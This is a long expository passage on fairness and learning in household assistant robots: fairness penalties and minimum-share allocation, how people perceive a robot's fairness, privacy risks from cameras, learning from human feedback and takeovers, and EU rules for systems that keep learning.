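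Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight each issue gets. Zhu and colleagues argue that risk should carry the heaviest penalty because a collision can hurt someone, but they weighted all four issues equally in the experiment. If risk had counted 2.4 times as much as each of the other issues, the REINFORCE robot would have scored worse with the detector than without it. A designer could avoid this trade-off by setting a separate limit on risk, as in the constrained methods described earlier.

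The scores also measure only gaps between groups, so they can't show whether service is good. Behaviour that counted as fair in this study had an average response distance of 1.78 metres, which is outside the range that Zhu and colleagues call appropriate. The published reward has no separate term for serving customers. A robot that ignored every customer and kept its distance would have no gaps and would earn the maximum of 4. The trained robots did not do this, but the reward allows the same levelling down as other gap penalties.

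Chance can also create gaps. The robot served 30 customers in each round of training, so with six racial categories, a round might include about five customers from each. If the robot ignored only one customer, that customer's group would get a willingness score of 0.2. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, such accidents always add to the score instead of cancelling out.

A more basic limit of the simulation is that customers' identities and positions are random, so race and age have no bearing on the task. The designers could have stopped the policy from using these facts by not supplying them, but a designer can't simply remove them from a real robot's camera images. The simulation also omits most of what would make service unequal in a real restaurant, such as soft voices, poor lighting and wheelchairs between closely spaced tables. Simulated customers don't flinch, complain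 or go elsewhere next time. Zhu and colleagues left sexism out of the later analysis because their simulated examples did not include it.

Still, the PPO result shows that a penalty based on people's judgements can make a policy more even in several respects at once. The detector's results matched a manual check 98% of the time, but that check appears to have been a fixed threshold applied to the same scores, so the match is weak evidence that new observers would agree with the detector.

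### A guaranteed share for each person

Claure took a simpler approach, which guarantees every person a minimum share of the robot's help. The robot decides which member of a team gets each resource, such as the next part to assemble. The members differ in skill, which the robot does not know at first and learns from their results.

The algorithm builds on the upper confidence bound, the rule behind the LinUCB program in the pain study. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each person's success rate so far and picks whoever has the highest total. A common version is

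score = success rate + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of decisions so far and n is the number of times this person was chosen. Suppose that after 100 decisions, one teammate has had 80 turns and succeeded in 80% of them, while another has had 20 turns and succeeded in 50%. Their scores are about 1.14 and 1.18, so the weaker teammate gets the next turn. But the bonus shrinks as the robot learns more, so in the long run the weaker teammate hardly gets any turns.

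Claure's version adds a minimum rate at which the robot must choose each person throughout the task. With a minimum of 25%, this team would succeed in about 72.5 of every 100 turns, compared with 80 if the stronger member took every turn. Claure proved that the loss from having to learn people's skills has a similar limit with or without the minimum.

In an online study, 290 people played a cooperative form of Tetris in which the algorithm decided who controlled each falling block. Claure varied the weaker player's share of the blocks and found that this significantly affected people's trust in robots. In other experiments, unfair allocation led to tension in teams, and people who received more from a machine felt they had power over their teammates. So if the robot favours Ben, it may also change how he and Ada get on.

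A minimum share would be easy to explain to both of them. The robot might guarantee Ada 40% of completed requests, and because the minimum applies throughout, it could not neglect her for a month and catch up later. But the guarantee doesn't cover the quality of help, so the robot could still bring Ada cold soup. Rewarding skill also fits a home badly. A team may do best if the robot gives parts to whoever uses them well, but at home the person who makes least use of each minute of help may need it most.

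### How people judge a robot as it works

People's sense of fairness can change while the robot is still working. Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* with 40 people who played Space Invaders, a game of shooting alien ships, against a robot called Shutter. A second robot, Nao, could help either player by shooting aliens on their side of the screen. Each participant played three two-minute games. In the first, Nao divided its help equally. In each of the other two, it helped only one player for a minute and divided its help equally for the other minute. The unequal minute came first in one game and second in the other. Nao favoured the participant in half of the cases and Shutter in the rest, and each participant saw the same player favoured in both games.

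Afterwards, the participants watched recordings of their games and rated Nao's fairness towards them from 1 to 5 at the beginning, middle and end. In the equal game, the ratings did not change significantly. When the favouritism came first, the average rating fell from 2.88 to 1.92 by the middle. A minute of equal help raised it only to 2.22, which was not a statistically significant increase. When the favouritism came second, the rating fell from 3.28 in the middle to 1.82 at the end.

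People rated the whole game about equally low whether the favouritism came early (1.60) or late (1.63), compared with 3.48 for the equal game. Claure and colleagues had expected late favouritism to do more damage, because people tend to remember recent events best. Given these ratings, a robot that ignores Ada all morning may gain little credit for treating her equally in the afternoon. The study did not test whether extra help would make up for earlier neglect.

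People who benefited from the favouritism also tended to call it unfair, but they felt closer to the robot than those who lost out did. They gave Nao an average overall rating of 2.45, compared with 1.96 from those who lost out, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those who lost out more often suspected that the robot was biased.

Most of the participants were in their twenties, the games were short and the rival was a robot, so a grandmother who depends on a machine every day might respond differently. The players could also see how much help the other side received, but Ada may not. She may think the robot is fair because she never sees how fast it answers Ben, or unfair because she hears it in his room while it is cleaning up after both of them. Her opinion is important evidence about how it feels to live with the robot, but measuring how the robot divides its help requires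 a record of both residents' requests.

### Cameras and the people behind them

A household robot that serves everyone equally well may still expose them to strangers. In December 2022, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that pictures taken inside homes by test versions of a Roomba vacuum had ended up in private social media groups. One showed a woman on the toilet. The maker, iRobot, had sent the pictures to a company whose workers labelled objects in them so that the vacuums could learn to recognise furniture and obstacles. Some of these workers had shared the pictures online. iRobot said that these were development machines and that their users had agreed to send in video, but probably few of them expected strangers to discuss it online.

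Humanoid robots can record more of a home than a robot vacuum, which stays near the floor. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists cameras in the robot's head and palms, so the robot can film the inside of any drawer it opens. At Tau, the pilot needs to see the room to steer the robot, and the company uses data from its cleanings to train later models. The person who books the service can agree to this, but a grandmother, guest or child in the home may never have had the choice.

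The loss of privacy is also uneven, because the person who most needs help at home usually spends the most time there. If a robot records for eight hours every day and Ben is out during those hours on weekdays, it can film Ada for up to 56 hours a week and Ben for up to 16.

Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, suggested three rules in the article by 苏. Robots should process images on board as far as possible, collect only what the task requires, and protect what they keep with separate hardware, encryption, access limits and audits. These rules would have made the Roomba leak much less likely. The first is hard to follow when a person pilots the robot remotely, because the images have to leave the home for the pilot to see them. A company could at least block the pilot's view in bathrooms and bedrooms unless a resident allows it, and tell everyone in the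 home when a person is watching.

Remote piloting can also introduce unfairness. If pilots hurry with some households and take care with others, a robot trained on recordings of their work may do the same when it operates on its own.

### Field data that would settle the question

A useful field study would put the same robot, with the same policy, into homes where people of different ages, voices and mobility live together. For each request, it would record how long the person waited, how close the robot came to them, whether it completed the task and whether a pilot took over. The study would need to log requests without relying on the robot's microphone, for example with the call button suggested earlier. Researchers should also count people who ask less often over time or send the robot back.

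Ada and Ben may ask the robot for different things, so some comparisons should be controlled tests. Both could ask for the same glass of water from the same chair, in random order. If the robot still takes longer for Ada, the difference isn't due to the task or the distance. The voice and walking-frame tests suggested for auditors could then help find the cause.

Such a study need not be large. Suppose the robot completes 90% of requests from younger residents and 80% from older ones. If the outcomes were independent, researchers would need about 200 requests from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. But outcomes for the same person tend to be similar. With 60 requests per person and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, researchers would need about 1,350 requests from each group, which 23 residents in each group could make in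 a week.

Injuries would take much longer to compare. If the robot struck younger people once in 10,000 requests and older people twice, researchers would need about 235,000 requests from each group to detect the difference, even if every request were independent. About 75 people in each group would make that many requests in a year. Makers will probably have to pool their accident records to get enough data, and they would need to record the age and mobility of the person involved, whether a pilot was in control and which version of the policy the robot was running.

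## Whether human feedback can train agents with camera input and nonlinear decisions

If a field study showed that a robot gives Ada worse service than Ben, people would have to correct the robot through ratings, comparisons or takeovers, and the robot would have to apply their judgements to new camera images. Robots have learned short manual tasks this way, some in under an hour. No theory guarantees that such feedback will work, and none of the robot experiments below tested whether it also teaches a robot how to behave around people.

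### Why people can judge only a sliver of cases

A robot with ten on-off sensors, such as door contacts and light switches, can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. A person who spent ten seconds judging each one would finish in under three hours. With thirty sensors there are about a billion situations, and the same person would need 340 years without a break. Cameras allow far more situations than that. One colour image of 128 by 128 pixels holds 49,152 numbers, and the cameras of the robot in *BEE* produce more than 50 times as many at once.

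The agent therefore has to generalise, or predict from a few judged cases how people would judge the rest. This is easy if the judgement is a weighted sum of features that the robot can already measure. Suppose Ada rates how the robot passes her, and her rating is a weighted sum of its distance in metres and its speed in metres per second. She gives 3 to a pass at 1 metre and 0.5 metres per second, and 7 to a pass at 2 metres and the same speed. The extra metre added 4 points, so distance has a weight of 4, and speed must have a weight of −2 to bring the first rating down to 3. From these two ratings, the robot can predict her rating of any other pass, such as 4 for one at 1.5 metres and 1 metre per second.

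Many household judgements can't be expressed as a weighted sum of facts. If Ada is coming to eat and her chair is pushed in, the robot should pull it out. If she isn't coming and the chair is out, the robot should push it in. Otherwise, it should leave the chair alone. To reproduce this rule, a weighted sum would need "Ada is coming" and "the chair is out" to each raise the score above the threshold for moving the chair, but to leave it below the threshold when both are true. That is impossible, because two increases that are each large enough alone are also large enough together.

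When a reward model can follow any rule, a vast number of reward models fit the same answers. Ten on-off sensors can register 1,024 different situations, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort these into good and bad. Each answer about a new situation halves that number, so after 300 answers 2⁷²⁴ ways still fit, a number with 218 digits. Which one the agent ends up with depends on the design of its network and how engineers trained it.

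A camera makes both problems worse because it supplies only pixels. The network has to compute features such as "distance from Ada" and "chair pushed in" from those pixels before it can weigh them.

### How many questions are enough

A query is one request for a human judgement, and query complexity is the number of queries an agent needs to learn a good policy. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) proved an upper limit on query complexity for a two-phase method. The agent first explores without any reward and records what it encounters. It then selects some of the recorded situations and actions, and a person says whether each action was good or bad.

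The agent selects questions on which two reward models can differ widely even though they nearly agree on every question selected so far. Answers to these questions rule out the most reward models. The selection doesn't depend on earlier answers, so Ada could answer all the questions in one sitting.

Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of queries grows no faster than

H × D² / Δ²

H is the number of steps in one run of the task. D measures the complexity of the set of reward models the agent considers. Δ is the margin by which the person's chance of answering correctly exceeds 50%, so someone whose chance is always at least 80% has a Δ of 0.3. If D doubles, the limit quadruples. If Ada has trouble seeing the screen and answers correctly only 60% of the time, her Δ is 0.1 and the limit is nine times as high as for someone at 80%. A maker that gives everyone the same number of questions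 may therefore learn less about what Ada wants.

The formula does not include the complexity of the surroundings or the accuracy of the final policy. A robot in a complicated home must explore for longer, but this doesn't take more of Ada's time. Standard methods need a reward for every step, and halving their error can take four times as many rewards.

In a small simulation with a linear reward, an agent that selected its questions needed about 70 questions to come within 0.02 of the best policy, while one that did not select them needed about 200. As the formula predicts, the error was smaller when people were more reliable. With a fixed number of queries, the average error fell from 0.05 to 0.005 when Δ rose from 0.02 to 0.1.

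The proof assumes that one of the agent's reward models correctly describes the person's answers, and that the person does better than chance by the margin Δ on every possible question. Both assumptions are hard to satisfy in a flat. Kong and Yang left tests with deep neural networks to later work.

### The trouble with a single neuron

D is the larger of two measures. One reflects how many clearly different models the set contains. The other, the eluder dimension, is the length of the longest list of cases in which each new case can still come as a surprise. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use the following version. If f* is the true reward model, every case xᵢ on the list needs a rival model fᵢ such that

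|fᵢ(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| > ε  and  Σ (fᵢ(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ))² ≤ ε², summed over all earlier cases xⱼ

The rival nearly matches the truth on all the earlier cases but is wrong by more than ε on the new one, so the agent could still be wrong about the next question even if someone had answered every earlier one.

For weighted sums of d inputs, the length of this list grows roughly in proportion to d, so ten times as many inputs make it about ten times as long. The picture changes with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), one of the simplest building blocks of a neural network. It adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues proved that the eluder dimension for one such unit with d inputs is at least

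(R/4ε)^(d/2)

where R limits the size of the unit's weights. When R/4ε is 2, this comes to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for 20 inputs. For 200 inputs it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

The proof uses the fact that weights can make a unit respond only to inputs pointing in nearly one direction and output 0 for everything else. A space with many dimensions contains an enormous number of directions far enough apart that no unit responds to two of them. If there are 1,024 such directions, a person's approval of the robot's conduct in 1,023 of them gives it no information about the last one.

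Kong and Yang define the measure by letting the permitted error shrink towards zero. This makes it infinite for a ReLU unit, so their limit guarantees nothing there. Even a value of 1,024 would become about a million in their formula, because they square the measure.

This worst case weakens a guarantee but does not prove that feedback must fail. The list consists of the hardest cases an opponent could pick, whereas a home robot's camera repeatedly shows the same floors, furniture and people. Li and colleagues also note earlier findings that guarantees based on the eluder dimension can be too loose.

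Nonlinear rules are not always hard to learn, either. A parity rule depends on whether an odd number of chosen facts are true, and the rule about Ada's chair is a parity rule with two facts. The set of all parity rules on 20 on-off facts has an eluder dimension of at most 20, although a model built on a weighted sum would need at least 1,023 features to express them. The difficulty depends on how much each answer rules out. Nobody can work this out in advance for the networks that robots use, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

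### Fifteen minutes of feedback

An early experiment showed that a network could learn from images with far less feedback than the worst case suggests. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. Each watched it play for 15 minutes and signalled whether its behaviour was good or bad, giving about 1,000 signals per session.

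The agent received the two latest images of the game, a total of 51,200 numbers. Before anyone gave feedback, the researchers used images from random play to train an encoder, a network that compresses the images to 100 numbers from which a second network can approximately restore them. People's feedback then had to train only a small network, which used the 100 numbers to predict the feedback for each of four actions. The agent always took the action with the highest predicted feedback. It also stored all the feedback and learned from it repeatedly, updating its network more often than people responded.

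After seven minutes, the agents scored higher on average than their trainers did playing the game themselves, and six of the nine trainers had trained an agent that played better than they did. An older version of the method, which predicted feedback from a weighted sum of the inputs, learned nothing useful from the same images in the same time. Two standard reinforcement learning methods without human feedback also failed in 15 minutes.

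So feedback can train a nonlinear policy on images, at least when the images are as alike as those of one bowling lane. Much of this success is due to the encoder, but the encoder is also a risk for Ada. It is trained to reconstruct whole images, so omitting something small and rare adds little to its error. Suppose a walking frame fills 1% of the picture in 2% of the training images. It then accounts for 0.02% of all the pixels, and the encoder may leave it out of its 100 numbers. If it does, and engineers fix the encoder before feedback begins, as Warnell and colleagues did, feedback cannot teach the robot to treat the frame differently, because the policy receives the same input with or without it.

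Delayed feedback is another difficulty. People need time to react, and the bowling trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell. Warnell and colleagues therefore applied each signal to everything the agent had done between 4 and 0.2 seconds earlier, which covers about 76 images at 20 images a second. This worked better than assuming a narrower range of delays, but a fixed window suits some people more than others. If Ada presses the button five seconds after the robot cuts across her path, the window no longer includes that mistake, and the robot loses points for what it did afterwards.

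### Borrowing from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced the number of answers needed by training the reward model in advance rather than by selecting better questions. They trained it on comparisons from ten earlier tasks, such as handling windows and drawers, using a method that looks for a starting point from which a few corrections are enough to learn a new task. Each time new answers came in, they reset the model to that starting point and retrained it on all the answers.

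On simulated tasks where a program answered the queries, Hejna and Sadigh's method generally matched the results of an earlier method, PEBBLE, with a twentieth of the queries. PEBBLE had needed up to 50,000 queries for some of the tasks. In some tests the new method needed about a hundred or fewer, which a person can manage, so Hejna and Sadigh also tried it with real people.

These people struggled with the questions because the program selected pairs of clips on which its reward models disagreed most, and the two clips often looked identical to a human. This is also a problem for the theory, because Kong and Yang select questions by a similar principle and assume that people answer all of them with the same minimum reliability. If Ada can't tell two clips apart, her Δ for that question is close to zero, however informative her answer would be to the robot. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip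 such questions and included more randomly chosen ones.

Experience from earlier tasks can also mislead a robot. In one test, the robot had to close a door and could do so by slamming its arm into it. The pretrained model pushed it to grasp the handle first, while PEBBLE, which didn't have this bias, made progress. A robot whose earlier tasks all took place around people who walk unaided may carry similar biases into Ada's flat. Hejna and Sadigh expect training a reward model from scratch to work better when a task is very unlike the earlier ones. The people whose situation is least familiar to the robot would then have to answer many more questions.

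### Taking over the controls

Most recent work on real robots uses takeovers, in which an operator watches the robot practise, takes control when it goes wrong and guides it back to the task. Unlike a rating or comparison, a takeover shows the robot what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

A leading example is HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues, 2025). It adds the operator's corrections to both the original demonstrations and the robot's own experience, as Lin, Deng and colleagues explain in *UniIntervene++* (2026), and trains the policy on a mixture of the two. The robot can improve on the operator because it still learns from reward and need not copy every correction. But somebody has to watch all the time and intervene often.

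*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives much of this work to a second model, which predicts the result of the robot's next action and how close that result is to success. When progress stalls, the model finds a similar failure in a memory of past interventions and steers the robot towards the good state that followed that failure.

The model decides when to step in by calculating a risk. It adds up recent shortfalls in progress, giving older ones less weight, and multiplies the total by the distance left to success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot should advance by 0.02 at each step on a scale from 0 to 1 but has stood still for three steps, and that each shortfall counts for 0.9 times as much as the one after it. The total is 0.02 + 0.018 + 0.0162 = 0.0542. At 0.3 on the scale, the distance left is 0.7, so the risk is 0.7 × 0.0542, or about 0.038. At 0.9, the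 risk is only about 0.005, so the model waits longer to step in when the robot has almost finished.

Both teams tested HIL-SERL and their own systems on five tasks with the same type of robot arm, though the two sets of tasks were not identical:

| Test | Method | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
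| Lin and colleagues | HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| Lin and colleagues | UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| Lin and colleagues | UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

Deng and colleagues report 57% fewer human interventions and an 8.6% higher success rate. The 8.6% is a relative increase and amounts to seven percentage points. With 20 trials for each of five tasks, the standard error of that difference is about five points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the later test, the two methods had the same average success rate. The evidence for the fall in human control is much stronger, since the fall was large in both tests.

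During training, UniIntervene++ learns when to give control to the learned policy, to a controller that steers the robot back to a successful demonstration, or to a task-specific program that runs movements such as grasping and holding in sequence. From time to time it runs the learned policy alone to measure its progress. While the robot learned to transfer a ring, the policy's share of control rose from about 36% to 91%, and its success rate in tests rose from zero to 88%. Training took 29 to 131 minutes per task.

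These systems save the operator a great deal of work, but they only automate help with the task. If the robot pushes past Ada on its way to the kitchen, the model won't step in because the robot is making excellent progress. A person watching would take over. Deng and colleagues say that rare and unsafe failures still need human supervision, and that recovery is less reliable for failures missing from the memory.

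### Late and clumsy corrections

The timing of takeovers is also less precise than it looks. For *GAINS* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues asked two operators to watch 100 videos of failing robots five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions shifted by over 10 frames (a third of a second) between viewings. For one operator, 13% shifted by more than 100 frames (3.3 seconds). The same person can therefore label the same behaviour as acceptable in one viewing and as a failure in another.

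Their method accounts for this by learning the whole range of returns an action might bring, whereas most agents learn only the average. The robot then compares several actions by their worse outcomes. Suppose one action leads to returns of 10, 10, 10 and −1, and another always leads to 7. The first has the higher average, 7.25, but the worse half of its outcomes averages 4.5, so the robot picks the second. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and plugging in a USB stick, the robot reached a success rate above 90% within 35 to 60 minutes.

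The same caution could work against Ada. The robot loses a point just before each takeover, so it learns to avoid situations in which operators tend to step in. If they often intervene when the robot is near someone with a walking frame, it may learn to keep away from her. This is a conjecture, because Zhang and colleagues had no people in their tasks. A test with people in the room should measure how often the robot approaches each of them.

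Human corrections to humanoid robots are often poor. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes operators who control a humanoid with their own body movements while looking through a headset. When they take over, even skilled operators hesitate, pull a hand back or need time to match the robot's posture. A method that simply copied the takeovers did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot learned to hesitate too.

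*ROVE* therefore separates the clumsy start of a takeover from the recovery that follows. It also rates situations by the better outcomes that followed them. If half the outcomes score 0 and half score 10, the average is 5. Counting underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates raises the estimate to 9, where the weighted errors balance: 9 × (10 − 9) = 1 × (9 − 0). Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard (20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster (30 trials).

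So one method leans towards the worse outcomes and the other towards the better ones, and both work on their own tasks. *GAINS* uses its estimate to choose a safe action while the robot is practising, and *ROVE* uses its estimate to decide which recorded actions to copy. In both cases, the designers couldn't assume that the human corrections were right.

### How researchers make the tasks learnable

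The robots in these studies learned from camera images. In Deng and colleagues' tests, two cameras each supplied an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. But the researchers had removed much of what makes a home difficult for a robot.

Most of the robots were single arms working at a table or board, and even the humanoid did not walk around. Success was easy to define, such as whether a USB stick was in its socket. Zhang and colleagues collected 20 demonstrations for each real task and used them to train a classifier to recognise success. In their simulations, people only decided when to intervene, and a trained program supplied the corrective movements.

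When Lin and colleagues removed the program that knew the structure of the task, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Without the controller that steered the robot back to a demonstration, success was 50% on one task and 47% on the other. Together, these two kinds of automated help ran the robot for more than half of all training steps. Human control could fall below 1% because engineers had already built a good deal of human knowledge into the system.

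Giving a robot that kind of head start in good conduct is much harder. Nobody has a program that lists the movements for passing Ada considerately, and a classifier for "she was not disturbed" would need judgements from her. The Figure home test used unfamiliar rooms, but it too scored chores. These experiments show that human feedback can train agents with camera input and nonlinear decisions to do manual tasks with a clear goal, given a pretrained network and some task-specific help. They do not show whether it can train good conduct around people.

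### Too little feedback about the people who differ

Even if the method works on average, it may work worse for some people, because feedback about them is scarce. Suppose people judge 300 episodes of a robot's behaviour and 5% involve a wheelchair user. That makes 15 episodes, against 285 for everyone else. If the robot fails in 20% of cases in both groups, the standard error of the measured rate is

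√(0.2 × 0.8 / 15) ≈ 0.103 for the wheelchair user

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 285) ≈ 0.024 for the rest

The standard error of the failure rate is 2.4 percentage points for the others but 10 points for the wheelchair user. The 95% range is therefore roughly 15 to 25% for the others and about zero to 40% for the wheelchair user. Even if the robot failed the wheelchair user twice as often, these 300 episodes would probably not show it.

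Less common mistakes may never appear. If the robot blocks the wheelchair's path in one episode out of 20, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 episodes shows it. The reward model then has no example from which to learn that blocking a wheelchair is bad. Measuring the wheelchair user's failure rate as precisely as everyone else's would take 285 episodes with that user. People could either judge 5,700 episodes in the same proportions or simply include more episodes with the wheelchair user.

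Reducing human control makes the shortage worse. At the average rate for UniIntervene++, a training run of 82,000 steps would include about 630 steps under human control. If 5% of those involved the wheelchair user, the robot would learn how to behave around that person from about 32 steps of human correction, which may last no more than a few seconds.

An agent that selects its own questions could do better. Reward models' predictions differ most where they have little data, so the method of Kong and Yang might select questions about wheelchairs far more often than one time in 20. But it can select only from situations it has already recorded. And if its encoder doesn't distinguish a wheelchair from an ordinary chair, the agent will treat the two as the same case and won't select extra questions about wheelchairs.

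### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could test this by training the same robot in four ways, each with 300 judged episodes in which it moves around a room with people in it. Wheelchair users would be involved in 15 of the episodes in the first and 150 in the second. In the third, the robot would choose which recorded episodes people judged. The fourth would repeat the second but also give the robot the position of each person and wheelchair from sensors in the room, so that it did not have to find them in the images. Wheelchair users should judge the episodes that involve them, since someone watching a video may not notice that the robot has left too little space for a wheelchair to turn.

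Afterwards, each robot would face new episodes with equal numbers of people from both groups. The researchers would record how close it came to people, whether it blocked anyone, how often it approached people to help and whether it finished the task. If the episodes were independent, about 80 per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 40% and 20%. Episodes with the same trained robot are not independent, so the team would have to repeat the training, perhaps ten times for each arrangement. If each run took as long as the longest that Lin and colleagues reported, the 40 runs would need about 87 hours of robot time.

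If the gap between the groups shrank when wheelchair users appeared in half the judged episodes, a shortage of feedback would be at least part of the cause, and makers could fix it by recruiting differently. If the gap shrank only when the robot also received people's positions, the encoder would be the more likely cause, and more feedback of the same kind would not help. If the gap remained under all four arrangements, that would suggest a problem with the judgements themselves, or with a room in which the robot can't give a wheelchair enough space whatever it has learned.

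## Whether present law covers agents that go on learning

Like an audit, such an experiment would describe a learning robot only as it was at the time. Product law has the same difficulty, because a regulator or testing body usually examines one version of a product and the maker then sells copies of it. A robot that goes on learning in Ada's flat may behave quite differently in autumn from the version that passed the tests in spring. If it changed its policy every night and every change needed a new approval, the maker would have to apply 365 times a year for a single home.

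Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have addressed this problem in similar ways. The maker describes in advance how the product may change, and the approval covers those changes. But this does not help with the many learning agents that need no approval.

### Which agents count as high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most of its duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. An agent can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or the decisions it helps make.

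For products, the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives two conditions, and an agent must meet both to count as high-risk. The agent must be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law must require an outside body to assess that product. A safety component is a part that prevents harm or whose failure would endanger people or property. Cameras that stop a factory robot when someone comes near are one example. Software that times the closing of lift doors also qualifies, even if its purpose is only to keep the lift moving efficiently, because a fault could injure someone.

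Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a program that tunes the flame in a gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A program that plans heating around a household's habits is not a safety component if its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. The thermostat agent in Indiana looks like the second program. But a cold house can make an 82-year-old ill, and the draft counts illness as harm to health, so whether the agent is a safety component may depend on who lives in the house.

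The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a similar limit to the Act itself. A system that serves only convenience, service efficiency or other non-safety purposes is a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety. Under the Commission's draft, inconvenience and minor lapses in service do not count as danger.

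The Act also lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, including healthcare. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, an agent that divides limited home-care hours among older people is high-risk. An agent that only identifies people in need of preventive care is not high-risk, provided nobody uses its output to rank or exclude them. Both examples come from the Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which were open for comment until 23 July 2026.

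### What the Act demands of systems that keep learning

Under the Act, the provider (the company that develops a high-risk system) must use data that represent the people the system will serve, and must look for biases that could harm someone's health, restrict their rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A provider that trained its agent only on the records of the Veterans Affairs pain trial, where one patient in eight was a woman, would struggle to meet this duty if it sold the agent to ordinary clinics.

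To compare groups, the provider has to know who belongs to which. EU data protection law normally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, though not age or sex. The European Parliament and Council have allowed providers to use sensitive data to find and correct bias when no other data would do. The provider must protect the data, delete them afterwards and keep them from other parties. This last duty could make it harder for an outside auditor to check the raw records. Providers of systems that are not high-risk have the same permission, but the Omnibus states that they have no duty to use it.

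A separate duty of oversight requires that staff be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are trusting it too readily, and override or stop it.

Article 15 of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, directly addresses the feedback loops that learning agents create. If a high-risk system keeps learning, its provider must design it to prevent biased results from shaping the data it later works from, or to limit this as far as possible. Suppose the pain agent estimates early on that patients who report little pain gain little from live sessions. It sends them recorded messages, some of them stop answering its daily calls, and it then has even less evidence of what a live session would do for them. The provider would have to design the agent to avoid this, for example by having it offer every patient an occasional live session.

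The law sets no numerical limit on how much of a feedback loop may remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. It also gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, whose images look different. In a feedback loop, the system itself causes the shift, so a provider can't discover it by testing on a fixed set of records.

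Article 43 of the same edition requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. Changes that a learning system makes to itself do not count as one if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents. Under Recital 128, the original assessment must also have covered these changes.

A provider could set limits on an agent's conduct, since it can't list every policy the agent might learn. It might declare, for instance, that the share of decisions leading to a live session will differ by no more than ten percentage points between women and men. This would be easier to check than a limit on how well patients recover. With the pain trial's patients, the agent would make about 210 decisions about women and 1,470 about men in ten weeks. If 40% of the decisions led to live sessions and the decisions were independent, the margin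 of error on the difference between the sexes would be about 7 points, compared with about 22 for recovery. The Act calls for a detailed description of the changes, but it does not settle whether limits like these would be detailed enough.

For most of the listed uses, including public services, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it can both write the limits and judge whether they are adequate.

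Technical standards could give providers firmer guidance, because the Act presumes that a system that meets an official harmonised standard complies with the matching duty. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. By that update, they had published one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Some national authorities have provided part of the missing guidance. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, has a section on how systems that continue to learn can degrade and what to do about it.

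### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The main dates for learning agents are now these:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| New Product Liability Directive | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
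| AI Act: high-risk uses, such as access to public services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements still to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act: older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the duties apply can also go on selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. It is unclear whether learning counts as such a change when an agent rewrites its own policy. If it does not, an agent launched in 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, however much its behavior changes. Otherwise, the exemption may end soon after the agent starts work.

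### Machines that change their behaviour

The new Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, explicitly refers to "self-evolving behaviour", which a machine develops through learning. The manufacturer must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct it. Its safety software must record data about safety-related decisions. Where relevant, the machine should respond to people appropriately and let them know what it is about to do.

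An outside body must assess a learning component that performs a safety function. The manufacturer can avoid this by giving the safety function to a component that does not learn. Suppose Ada's robot learns which errands to run, while a fixed program reads a laser scanner and stops the wheels whenever somebody comes within half a metre. The learned part then performs no safety function. Separating the two is probably good engineering, but as a result no outside body examines how the robot divides its help.

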